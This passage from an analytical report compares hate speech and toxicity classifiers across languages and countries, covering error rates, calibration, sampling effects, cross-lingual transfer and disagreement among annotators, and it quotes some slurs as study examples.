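This is good evidence that a shortage of labelled examples isn't the whole explanation, but it is weaker evidence for the mismatch explanation. With twelve samples, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9, and the English and American samples aren't independent because they share the same data sets. Jigsaw also used its own annotated comments to train Perspective, the best model in ten of the twelve samples, so the contents of academic data sets can't have caused Perspective's scores directly and could only be a proxy for something else.

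One possible explanation is that some countries' hate is easier to recognise. Tonneau and colleagues found that among hateful tweets scoring outside the top 1%, political hate was over-represented in ten of the twelve samples and hate about gender in seven. Religious and racial hate were mostly under-represented. An attack on Muslims usually names Muslims, whereas contempt for a party's voters can look like an ordinary political quarrel. If so, India's score may be high partly because so much of the hate there is religious and explicit. The score would then be a poor guide to how well other kinds of hate are detected there, such as caste abuse, which was too rare in the sample to measure separately.

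Some false positives were tweets that were offensive without being hateful, which made up on average about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. Others quoted hate speech to object to it, and some were replies that the annotators couldn't judge without seeing the tweet they answered.

### A larger sample and a newer model

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) examined 540,000 tweets from the same day using a stricter definition of hate. It applied Twitter's hate policy at the time, which protected groups defined by characteristics such as religion, nationality or gender, but not by politics. On average across the eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, less than half the earlier figure. Much of the difference presumably comes from leaving out politics, so the choice of definition can change the amount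 of hate to be found by more than any difference between two models.

This time the researchers also tested GPT-5.1, which is far more capable than the small language models in the first study. It caught much of the hate, but only by flagging many harmless tweets as well. The conventional classifiers also had no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall. Performance was again particularly poor in the non-European languages, and English again trailed several other European languages. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but nobody appears to have published a comparable test of them on a random sample of non-Western posts.

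Ranking tweets by score worked better than making yes-or-no decisions. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. But because only 0.29% of all tweets were hateful, roughly one in 22 of those top-scoring tweets was hateful.

Disagreement among annotators about what is hateful can't be the main reason the models did worst in Turkish in the original test. In the follow-up, Tonneau and colleagues report agreement using kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was highest for Turkish (0.65) and lowest for Spanish (0.36), even though the models did nearly best in Spanish. The groups of annotators were small, though, and people who agree may share a blind spot. The three Arabic annotators in the original study, for example, were all men under 30.

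### Harmless look-alikes in eleven languages

Random tweets show how models perform overall but contain too few examples of any one kind of hate for a close comparison. Sabadin and colleagues instead used artificial sentences from HateCheck and its multilingual version, which native speakers wrote or checked. In each language, they tested their five systems on about 140 examples of implicit hate and on a set of harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it, a denial of a hateful claim, or friendly swearing.

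The systems ranged from a simple word list to guard models released in 2025. The table gives results in seven of the languages for the two strongest systems, PolyGuard and the larger version of Qwen3Guard, which is made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The last column gives the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers, which is the average of the share of hateful sentences and the share of harmless sentences they judged correctly. For yes-or-no answers, balanced accuracy equals the AUC, so readers can compare it with the models' figures.

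| Language | Harmless flagged, Qwen3Guard | Harmless flagged, PolyGuard | Implicit hate missed, Qwen3Guard | Implicit hate missed, PolyGuard | AUC, Qwen3Guard | AUC, PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 61% | 9% | 1% | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 31% | 64% | 9% | 4% | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| German | 31% | 65% | 16% | 6% | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| French | 30% | 63% | 12% | 5% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
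| Mandarin | 23% | 61% | 24% | 6% | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Arabic | 29% | 69% | 63% | 16% | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 57% | 77% | 40% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The false-positive figures are alarming, but they don't mean that PolyGuard would flag 60% of ordinary harmless posts, because the test's designers chose these sentences for their difficulty. The comparison between languages is more useful. Moving from the small Qwen3Guard to either of the larger models raised the average AUC in nine languages from 0.65 to 0.81. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi it was unchanged. Both are among PolyGuard's seventeen training languages.

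The nine languages that improved were eight European ones and Mandarin. The larger Qwen3Guard came within 0.05 of native speakers in Mandarin and within 0.15 in English. The English comparison is a little unfair because HateCheck's designers kept only English sentences that most annotators had agreed on. In French, the models matched or beat the native speakers because the annotators had called more than half of the harmless sentences hateful. The results don't divide simply into West and non-West, but better models have brought almost no improvement on this task for two very large populations of users.

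Both guard models missed more of the implicit hate in romanised Hindi than in any other language. They also flagged the fewest harmless sentences there, so a report on false positives alone would make Hindi speakers look like the best-treated group. An older classifier in the same test missed only 19% of the implicit hate in romanised Hindi, so it isn't impossible to detect, but that classifier also flagged 58% of the harmless sentences.

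Some of the false alarms may have arisen because developers built all three guard models to judge requests to an AI system under a broad safety policy, while Sabadin and colleagues used them to find hate speech. This explains the gap between languages less convincingly, since the task was equally unfamiliar in all of them. HateCheck has also been public since 2021, so its sentences may have been in the models' training data. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour, including the kind of approach they recommend. They did not test any Tuteliq product, and they have released their code and the results for each sentence so that others can check the figures.

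### Word lists, thresholds and the German scores

One of the weaker systems in the same test, a word list that flags any sentence containing a listed word, helps show how a language ends up with one kind of error or the other. Its developers translated it from an Italian original. It flagged 53% of the harmless English sentences but only 4% of the Arabic ones and none of the romanised Hindi, because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari. It also missed every example of implicit hate in Arabic and romanised Hindi, and 61% of the English examples. Across the eleven languages, false positives and false negatives had a correlation of −0.91, because the list flagged more sentences, rightly or wrongly, in languages whose vocabulary it covered better.

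A learned classifier can produce a similar pattern if it is poorly calibrated, so that the same score means different things in different languages. The open classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested gave a typical harmless French sentence a score of 0.03 and a typical harmless Portuguese one 0.83. With a threshold of 0.5 for every language, it wrongly flagged more harmless sentences in Portuguese and missed more hateful ones in French. It separated hateful from harmless sentences about equally well in both languages.

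The best-documented case of poor calibration in a widely used model is Perspective's scoring of German. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024) collected German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, machine-translated them into English, and had Perspective score both versions for toxicity. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. Machine translation could have removed some of the swearing, so the researchers repeated the test with Italian tweets and found almost no difference between the Italian and English scores. When they translated the Italian tweets into German, the results were like those for the original German tweets.

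At a threshold of 0.7, a site would have removed ten times more of the tweets in German than in English translation. The scores also appeared to result from a fault, since a few values, identical to eight decimal places, made up more than 10% of all scores for tweets from German-speaking countries. Nogara and colleagues found no words that triggered these values. Summaries of Wikipedia articles in German showed the same spikes, but summaries in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese did not. The scores date from 2022 and 2023, and since Jigsaw didn't publish its changes to the model, it is unclear whether the fault persisted.

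The German error shows that Western users bear such errors too. It is also relatively easy to correct. If an error shifts or stretches a language's scores but leaves the posts in roughly the right order, a site can compensate by setting a separate threshold for that language. A separate threshold would help little with the guard models' Arabic scores, because an AUC of 0.59 means that the models often rank harmless sentences above hateful ones.

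### Why some language always comes last

Subtracting the best language's error rate from the worst's overstates the unfairness between languages when samples are small. If a model's true error rate is 10% in each of ten languages and researchers test 100 sentences in each, one language might show 6% and another 15% by chance. The measured gap would then be nine percentage points, although the true gap is zero. This happens because the subtraction uses the two most extreme results and adds their sampling errors together.

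Sampling error alone can produce a gap between languages. If the true error rate is 10% in each of ten languages and each is tested on 100 sentences, the standard error is 3 points, and the highest and lowest measured rates differ by about three standard errors on average. In simulations, Sabadin and colleagues got an expected gap of 9.2 points. It was still 4.6 points with 400 sentences per language, and 15.5 with twenty languages and 50 sentences each. Resampling the data, the usual way to estimate a margin of error, doesn't solve the problem, because the highest rate minus the lowest can never be negative and so the margin can never include a true gap of zero.

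They recommend shuffling the results among the languages many times to see how large a gap appears when language makes no difference. Their test sentences came from templates, and variants of one template tend to succeed or fail together, so they shuffled whole templates. With only about 20 templates of implicit hate per language, chance alone would produce a gap of 23.5 points for the larger Qwen3Guard. The actual gaps in missed hate were far too large to be luck. Between romanised Hindi and English, the gap was 68.6 points. With Hindi left out, the gap between Arabic and English was 54.9 points, against 20.1 expected by chance.

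The gaps in false positives, however, were no larger than chance would produce. The gap was 11.2 points for the larger Qwen3Guard, compared with 11.6 expected by chance, and 12.3 points for PolyGuard, compared with 12.6. This weakens the study's finding that PolyGuard both flagged the most harmless sentences in Arabic and missed unusually many hateful ones. The excess of missed hate is solid, but Arabic could rank first for false positives only because of which sentences were in the test.

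In the tweets from 2022, Kenya had the lowest average precision of the four countries, but its margin of error extends well above the American score, so the difference between the two may be due to chance.

### Borrowing data from other languages

If a language has few labelled examples, developers can try to borrow from other languages, as Jigsaw did with its single multilingual model. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) tested how well this works by training a model on hate speech in each of fourteen languages and running it on the other thirteen, with success measured by F1 score. Of the factors measured, similarity between the languages predicted success best (a correlation of 0.46), and the difference in the amount of data was a much weaker predictor (−0.19).

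A model trained on all fourteen languages scored higher than single-language models in English (98 instead of 96), French and Spanish, but much lower in Persian (64 instead of 80), Bengali (66 instead of 79) and Malay (62 instead of 78). Giving each language an equal share of the training data reduced these losses by only one to three points. Training on a few languages that had transferred well to one another worked better, and raised the scores to 83 in Persian and Bengali and 80 in Malay.

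Some of the groups included languages from different families. A model trained on Indonesian scored 79 in Persian, nearly as well as one trained on Persian. From reading examples, Bokaei and colleagues hypothesize that shared religious and political themes may help. The Persian training set was also much smaller than the Indonesian one, which could explain part of the result. About half the test posts in most languages were hateful, so these scores don't measure how well the models would do on a real platform.

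The examples also suggest which kinds of hate models can detect across languages. A model trained on Spanish caught crude insults to feminists in Chinese but missed a remark about a Tang emperor whose reputation the Yang family had ruined, which a Chinese reader would recognise as belittling women. A model trained on Korean did better with such remarks. If that pattern holds generally, a global model trained on data from other languages will catch insults that resemble those in its training data and miss local ones.

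### Languages with few tests

All these figures come from languages that researchers have been able to test. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 27 sets of safety tests and finds only seven that concentrate on low-resource languages, meaning those with little digital text or few research tools. Bengali, with about 230 million native speakers, usually counts as one. The Indigenous languages of the Americas, the languages of Central Asia and those of much of sub-Saharan Africa are largely absent. Among tests of general ability, nine out of ten concentrated on low-resource languages, so it is evidently possible to find native speakers to write test questions.

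When a study or tool doesn't cover a language, there may also be no error rate to report for it. *HATEDAY* covered only languages for which academics had already published a hate speech data set. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) compared five language models on hate speech in Urdu but left out Perspective because it doesn't support the language. Hateful Urdu posts missed on a site that uses Perspective therefore aren't counted as false negatives in anybody's statistics.

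*AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) collects tweets in fifteen African languages, including Hausa, Swahili, Amharic, Somali and Zulu. Apart from two varieties of Arabic, none is on Perspective's list of languages. The usual crowdsourcing sites had no workers for these languages, so the team trained native speakers and put one in charge of quality for each language. Twitter's search tools could pick out only Amharic and Tigrinya by language, so the researchers built their own program to identify the rest.

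The researchers found that how well models detected hate depended heavily on the language, and that training on several languages could help where data was scarce. The collection is better suited to training and comparing models than to estimating how often they fail in daily use. Because hateful tweets are rare, the team searched for keywords and, in eight of the languages, had annotators pick out likely candidates first. Some categories are still very small, such as the 147 hateful tweets in the Zulu set. If developers kept a fifth of those for testing and a model caught 70% of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 83%. The Twi set has only 180 neutral tweets out of 3,901, so it provides little evidence about false positives.

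Muhammad and colleagues searched for Hausa tweets containing words that native speakers considered hateful or abusive, but most of the tweets in the first batch turned out to be harmless. One of the words was "aboki", which means "friend" in northern Nigeria but which people in the south also use as an insult.

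## Where a model's error ends and disagreement about offence begins

If a model flags a tweet containing "aboki", a reader from northern Nigeria may think it's a false positive, while a reader from the south thinks the model is correct. To calculate an error rate, researchers have to count one of them as right. They usually decide by majority vote among annotators, but they can also apply a written rule or ask the people the text is about. These three methods sometimes give different answers.

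### What supplies the right answer

When labels are decided by majority vote, annotators in the minority count as mistaken. This is reasonable if dissent is mostly carelessness, because careless mistakes tend to cancel out as more people vote. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic dialects, reviews evidence that dissent often has other causes. In one experiment, people judged whether one sentence followed from another, which depends much less on taste than judging offence does, and their disagreements persisted as the researchers collected more ratings.

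A written rule replaces the annotators' opinions with those of whoever wrote it. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish labelling by fixed rules from labelling by personal judgement. (They call these prescriptive and descriptive, words that *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* uses for something else.) A platform that enforces a policy needs labels made by rule, while a researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs their personal judgements. To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 annotators:

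| What the group received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 74% | 0.20 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 73% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

The short definition made no measurable difference. *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Roß, Rist and colleagues, 2016) had found much the same with messages about refugees in Europe. Readers who saw a definition moved their opinions towards it, but their ratings did not become more reliable. Jigsaw's one-sentence definition of toxicity may therefore have done little to override its crowd workers' own sense of rudeness.

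When annotators disagree under detailed guidelines, either someone has misapplied a rule or the rule has a gap, and the developers can correct both. When annotators rely on personal judgement, a disagreement may be a real difference of opinion or a mistake, and the labels don't show which. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) counts a label as an error only if the annotator gave it for an invalid reason, such as carelessness, a misread instruction or a fault in the interface. It cites an analysis of two data sets in which people chose between AI answers. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and error alone accounted for less than a quarter of those disagreements.

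*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) defines error without assuming a shared right answer. Each person judges a sentence more than once, and a label is an error if it doesn't fit that person's own idea of what is offensive. Two people may disagree over "You're being ridiculous" and both stick to their view, without either making an error. Two others may both consider sarcasm offensive, but if one of them regularly misses it in "Whatever you say, boss", that person is making an error by their own standard. Neither can settle on an answer for "Oh, that's just perfect", because the sentence is ambiguous without its context.

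This suggests testing labels from abroad by giving the annotators the fact they lacked, such as the meaning of a word or the preceding comment, and asking them again. If they change their verdict, the original label was a mistake, and a model that learned from it learned a mistake. If they keep their verdict, the disagreement is about offence. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a data set of toxic comments in context, reviewed their own disagreements and tried to separate errors from cases where both answers were right, cases that followed from an earlier disagreement, and cases that fitted none of these. They often found a single disagreement hard to classify by itself.

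The people a text is about can also set the standard for what counts as offensive. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares ratings by members of a group with ratings by outsiders. It defines "missed harm" as harm that members see and outsiders overlook, and "amplified harm" as harm that outsiders see and members don't. Outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. For content about Latinos, Mexicans and Muslims, missed and amplified harm were closer to balanced. Deferring to a group's members can therefore mean flagging less. It also doesn't guarantee a single answer, since members can disagree among themselves. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, starts from the hypothesis that agreement within communities is low for text containing slurs.

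### What a majority vote hides

In *HateXplain*, a widely used English data set, three crowd workers labelled each of 20,148 posts as hateful, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports that the workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. A model trained on the majority labels had an overall accuracy of 69%, but it matched the majority label on about 80% of the test posts on which the workers had agreed and only 58% of the disputed ones.

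Part of that drop comes from the labels. When three annotators split two to one, one picked at random matches the majority only 67% of the time, and a fourth would probably do slightly worse. The model's 58% is therefore not far below what a human might score. Its confidence is harder to justify, averaging 0.71 when it was wrong about posts that the annotators had split between hateful and offensive. A version that modelled each annotator separately averaged 0.50 on such mistakes, but it was less accurate on disputed posts.

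Carelessness doesn't explain these disputes well. The workers had also highlighted the words that justified their labels. Among pairs who differed over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, 58% highlighted sets of words that overlapped by at least half, and some chose exactly the same words. They had evidently noticed the same things but disagreed about whether they amounted to hate. With three workers per post and no information about their backgrounds, Muhumuza and colleagues couldn't tell whether culture had anything to do with these disagreements.

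They focus mainly on disagreement over whether a post was hateful or offensive, which accounted for 42.6% of the disputed test posts. The other 57.4% matter more for a toxicity model. At least one worker called each of those posts normal while another called it offensive or hateful, so they disagreed about whether a site should flag the post at all.

### Twenty-one countries rate the same comments

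In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) tested whether judgements of offence vary from place to place. They recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to rate English comments from Jigsaw's public data sets. Each person rated 40 of the 4,554 comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", and at least three people in every region rated each comment. All participants reported a high level of English and passed checks based on obviously harmless sentences.

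The regions' majority votes split evenly on some comments, including these:

| Comment | Offensive | Not offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Complains about transgender athletes and students, and blames feminism | Arab countries, Latin America, North America, Oceania | India and Singapore, East Asia and Vietnam, sub-Saharan Africa, Western Europe |
| Asks whether growing American support for abortion, same-sex marriage and even theft changes God's law | Arab countries, India and Singapore, Latin America, North America | East Asia and Vietnam, Oceania, sub-Saharan Africa, Western Europe |
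| Calls a man a hypocrite and child predator, and dares Trump supporters to defend him as a Christian | India and Singapore, Latin America, Oceania, sub-Saharan Africa | Arab countries, East Asia and Vietnam, North America, Western Europe |

None of these splits divides the West from everywhere else. North America and Western Europe took opposite sides on two of the three comments.

The examples are also weaker evidence than they look, because a region's verdict on a comment may rest on three people. If exactly half of the people in every region found a comment offensive, the regions would not differ, yet eight panels of three would still split four against four 27% of the time. Davani and colleagues picked their examples from the most divided of 4,554 comments, so some of the splits may be due to chance.

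Their measurements of agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, are more informative. Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 among people from the same region, and from 0.09 to 0.11 between a region's people and outsiders. In six of the eight regions, people agreed significantly more with one another than with outsiders. The difference was largest in sub-Saharan Africa (0.14 against 0.10), while the East Asian group, which included Vietnam, showed no difference. Region has a detectable effect, but even people from the same region agreed only slightly more than they would by chance.

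The choice of comments lowered these figures. Davani and colleagues selected half of them because Jigsaw's original annotators had been divided, and another 40% because they mentioned gender, sexual orientation or religion. Contentious comments attract disagreement anywhere. In *Online hate ratings vary by extremes*, Salminen, Almerekhi and colleagues (2019) analysed 5,665 ratings of 1,133 comments and found that people agreed more at the extremes of a hate scale than in the middle. Tonneau and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary tweets and report an average kappa of 0.47 across languages and 0.57 across the samples from English-speaking countries. Their task had less contentious material, a written rule and a yes-or-no answer, and the studies can't show how much each contributed to the higher agreement. *D3CODE* is good evidence that hard comments divide people everywhere, but it gives little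 indication of how often regions would disagree about ordinary posts.

Some of the measured disagreement may also come from misunderstanding. Participants in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they didn't understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and in the East Asian group. The comments came from English-language sites and often concerned American politics, so Americans are unlikely to have understood them least. Some participants elsewhere may have been reluctant to admit confusion, or unaware of it. Their ratings of comments they misunderstood would then look like differences in values.

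*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) compared how harshly the same participants rated on average. On a scale from 0 to 4, the averages were 1.19 in the Arab countries, 1.13 in Latin America, and 0.80 in both Oceania and the East Asian group. Giving half of the participants a short definition of extremely offensive language reduced the differences between regions but did not remove them. The Chinese participants gave unusually low ratings, possibly because of the makeup of that sample, in which more than two-thirds were aged between 30 and 50.

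Davani and colleagues then compared Perspective's scores with each region's majority votes. The scores matched the votes best in Latin America and the Arab countries, and worst in Oceania and the East Asian group. The poor match in Oceania counts against the idea that Perspective encodes a Western sense of offence, since the participants there were Australians and New Zealanders. The researchers suggest that the match may be low in those two regions partly because Perspective gives high scores and people there rarely called anything offensive. They also point out that many crowd workers live in the Global South, so Perspective's training labels may not have come from Westerners.

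### Five countries that share a language

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, gathered more votes per country. Their data set, *CREHate*, has 1,580 English posts, 980 of them from an existing collection dominated by American material. They found the other 600 on Reddit and YouTube by searching for words that residents of Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa had listed as hateful. Five annotators from each of those countries and the United States labelled every post as hateful or not, and the majority decided the country's label.

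All five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain. These figures need a baseline, because panels of five can disagree by chance even when their countries don't differ. If 30% of people in each of two countries would call a post hateful, the majority votes of two randomly chosen panels of five will differ 27% of the time.

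Lee and colleagues estimated that baseline by drawing two random groups of five from the 25 labels on each post, ignoring nationality, and repeating this 100,000 times. The random groups disagreed on about 19% of posts, compared with about 21% for countries, so most of the disagreement between countries would have appeared between any two panels of this size. The comparison probably understates the effect of nationality somewhat, because the random groups mixed annotators from five countries. Two separate panels from the same country would make a better baseline, but that would take ten annotators per country.

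The average also hides a pattern. Australia and Britain agreed more than the random groups did, as did Britain and the United States, while Singapore and South Africa were more than eight standard deviations below the random average. Luck can't produce that. The difficulty is knowing what did, because the annotators differed in more than nationality:

| Country | Recruitment platform | Annotators in their twenties | Agreement within the country (alpha) | GPT-4's match with the country's labels |
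|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon Mechanical Turk | 3% | 0.46 | 80.6% |
| Britain | Prolific | 28% | 0.43 | 79.7% |
| Australia | Prolific | 52% | 0.41 | 78.0% |
| South Africa | Prolific | 73% | 0.35 | 78.0% |
| Singapore | Tictag | 60% | 0.34 | 74.7% |

Singapore's labels differed most from those of the other countries, and it was the only country where Lee and colleagues recruited annotators through Tictag. Differences in platform and age can't fully explain the disagreement, because American and British annotators came from different platforms, differed greatly in age, and still agreed more than the random groups. But nobody can use these data to separate Singaporean opinion from the habits of Tictag's users.

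Singapore and South Africa also had the least agreement among their own annotators, as measured by alpha, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When a panel is divided, its majority label is partly luck, and comparing two such labels lowers agreement further. Lee and colleagues suggest cultural distance, a standard index of how much countries' norms differ, as an explanation. Across the ten country pairs, greater distance does correlate with lower agreement (−0.66). But the four largest distances all involve Singapore, so the correlation shows little more than that Singapore was different. Among those four pairs, Singapore and South Africa are the closest culturally, yet they agreed least.

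Annotators received a definition of hate speech and instructions to imagine how people of their nationality would see the post. Their labels therefore combine a rule, a personal judgement and a guess about their compatriots.

Lee and colleagues also tested language models against each country's labels. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, did best on American labels and worst on Singaporean ones. Ranking the countries by GPT-4's accuracy gives nearly the same order as ranking them by how much their annotators agreed with each other, which suggests that noisy labels were part of the reason. Noise can't explain the whole gap, because where all five annotators in a country had agreed, GPT-4 still matched 95% of the American labels and 87% of the Singaporean ones. GPT-3.5 did worst on South African labels instead. Naming the country in the prompt didn't help GPT-4. Its match with Singapore's labels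 fell from 74.7% to 73.3%, whereas *Hate Personified* reported gains from geographical cues.

A country's majority can also be the wrong judge of insults to its minorities. The writer of one Singaporean post complained that Malays act "holier than thou" and called this sickening. The Australian and British panels labelled the post hateful, but the Singaporean panel did not. Only about 5% of the Singaporean annotators were Muslim, and nearly all Malays in Singapore are, so the panel of five probably included no Malays. A model that gave the post a low toxicity score would match local opinion but might fail the people the post insults.

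### More variation between people than between countries

For *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, But More by Individual*, Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues (2018) collected 18,125 toxicity ratings by having crowd workers from 50 countries score the same comments. The differences between countries were highly statistically significant, but individual raters varied more. Using data from 21 countries, Davani and colleagues later attributed 39.5% of the variance in ratings to individuals, 2.9% to countries and 0.7% to regions. Measured in standard deviations, the variation from countries and regions combined is about 0.3 times the variation from individuals.

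These shares describe how harshly people rate overall. People in two countries could give the same average rating but object to different comments, in one country to blasphemy and in the other to racism, and this calculation would show no difference. The percentages are good evidence that sensitivity varies within each country, but they don't show that people in different countries are offended by the same things.

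Moral values helped explain the ratings more than nationality did. People who cared more than their compatriots about avoiding harm to others gave higher ratings, by 0.14 points for each point on a moral questionnaire. A country's average level of this concern had no significant effect, though with only 21 countries the study could easily have missed one. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) also found, across four data sets of harmful language, that annotators' attitudes and particular words in the text strongly influenced the annotations. The patterns varied so much between data sets that the paper warns against generalising from any one.

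Inferring a person's judgement from their group's average is the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much knowing annotators' groups helps predict their individual labels. They trained a model to predict each annotator's labels, using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators, and added components shared by people of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people into random groups of the same sizes. The real groups gave no significant improvement over either the original model or the shuffled groups. For women, the F1 scores were 62.2 for the original model, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled ones.

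That model had already been trained on each person's labels for other comments, so information about their group could add little. A follow-up, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), removed this advantage by predicting the labels of people who were not in the training data. Giving a larger language model their age, gender, race and education still barely improved its predictions. However, neither experiment tested nationality, and all the annotators in the 2023 one were American. The results are a reason not to treat one Nigerian annotator as a spokesman for Nigeria, but they can't show that Nigerians and Americans have the same standards on average.

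Differences between countries can matter to a platform even when a person's country only weakly predicts their view. Suppose that 60% of people in one country and 40% in another, equally large, find a post offensive. Knowing someone's country raises the chance of guessing their view correctly from 50% to only 60%, yet the majorities in the two countries want opposite decisions. A platform that sets one threshold for a country is deciding for a whole population, so the average view matters.

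*Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (Ferrara, 2026) helps to narrow down what differs between cultures, although it covers what people write rather than how they judge it. Ferrara used a language model to find 3,323 hateful comments in English, Chinese and Malay on Singaporean pages, then used Cramér's V to measure how strongly the language a comment was written in predicted each feature of the hate. Cramér's V is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.25 for the group under attack, 0.15 for the kind of threat the group supposedly posed, 0.08 for the moral values the writer invoked and 0.07 for the emotion. Hateful comments in English most often targeted Muslims, mainland Chinese and LGBTQ people. Those in Chinese centred on tension between local and mainland Chinese, and those in Malay on religion and LGBTQ people.

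The similarities in tone may be somewhat exaggerated. The model labelled the Chinese and Malay comments using machine translations into English, which may have removed differences in phrasing. It also found contempt in at least 94% of the hateful comments in every language, which leaves little room for variation. The finding about targets still matters here, because which groups people attack in a place, and what names they use for them, are matters of fact. A model can be wrong about these facts without anyone having to decide how offensive the attack is.

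### Three hard cases

One Australian post in *CREHate* mentions special treatment for "abbos", a derogatory word for Aboriginal Australians. The panels in Australia, Britain and South Africa labelled it hateful, and those in Singapore and the United States did not. The dataset doesn't record whether the Americans and Singaporeans knew the word, and the sentence is garbled enough to confuse readers. If learning the word's meaning would have changed their labels, their original labels were mistakes about vocabulary.

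A model that scores the post low because it doesn't recognise the word makes the same mistake. The low score is an error because the local majority considers the post offensive, any rule against ethnic slurs would cover it, and there is no reason to think that Aboriginal readers would disagree. Perspective's failure to detect the Hindi insult was also an error. Disagreement about offence begins only when people who know the word differ over a particular use of it, for example by someone who has reclaimed it.

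Votes from abroad are a poor guide in such cases. On a British post that sneers at a "pikey", an insulting term for Travellers, only the Australian panel voted that it wasn't hateful. Pooling the five countries' votes would have given the right answer for both slurs, by four to one for the British post and three to two for the Australian one. But if two more panels had voted as the Singaporean and American ones did, the pool would have labelled the Australian post not hateful, and a model could then learn a wrong label that came from other countries' ignorance of the slur.

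The comment about God's law in *D3CODE* is different, because explaining its words probably wouldn't resolve the disagreement about it. It groups same-sex marriage with abortion and theft, and asks whether public support for them changes divine law. Most raters in both North America and the Arab countries found it offensive, but perhaps for opposite reasons. An American might object to seeing gay couples compared with thieves, and an Egyptian to the suggestion that a popular vote could affect God's law. The ratings don't include reasons, so even regions that gave the same rating may disagree about what makes the comment offensive.

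If raters use their personal judgement, a low score for this comment is a matter of disagreement. It matches the majority of raters in Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa but not in North America and the Arab countries, though the few raters in each region may not reflect wider opinion. If a site's rules forbid comparing gay people to criminals, the same score is an error under those rules. People can still disagree about the rule, and a more accurate model won't resolve that disagreement.

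Sarcasm can involve both error and disagreement about offence. Lee and colleagues examined 400 posts on which annotators from different countries had disagreed, and judged sarcasm to be the most common single reason, though they didn't ask the annotators. In one British post, the writer asks whether gay people have cards and whether the cards are sparkly. This could be a sneer, affectionate teasing or a gay person's own joke, and someone who doesn't know the expression "gay card" may miss the humour. Even specialists find it difficult to read sarcasm across cultures. Davani and colleagues mention an earlier study in which Indian linguists differed from American annotators in the sarcasm they detected.

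A low score for a post is an error if people who can see the rest of the conversation recognise the post as a sneer and agree that it is hateful. If they recognise the sneer but differ over whether something so mild counts as hate, the low score reflects a disagreement. Both can happen with the same post, when a model misses sarcasm that local readers recognise and those readers disagree about how bad it is. If the post appears without its thread or author, there may be no right answer. Lee and colleagues let *CREHate*'s annotators answer "I don't know" to such a post, but kept collecting labels until it had five from each country that were either "hateful" or "not hateful".

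## What happens when platforms act on these models

An annotator can answer "I don't know" to an ambiguous post, but a platform has to leave the post up, remove it or show it to fewer people. A wrongful removal can also affect the user's later posts, because on Facebook and Instagram it can add a "strike" to the account, and strikes bring penalties. According to a 2022 report by the consultancy BSR, an account penalised for hate speech may become harder to find in searches, or its posts may appear lower in other people's feeds. Meta, which owns both platforms, told users about the search penalty but not the feed penalty.

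Meta uses its own classifiers, some to detect hostile speech and others to detect breaches of its rules on terrorism. Outsiders can't run test sentences through them, as they could with Perspective. Most of the evidence therefore comes from documents that Meta wrote or commissioned, from the Oversight Board (which Meta set up to review its decisions), and from interviews with users and moderators.

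### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

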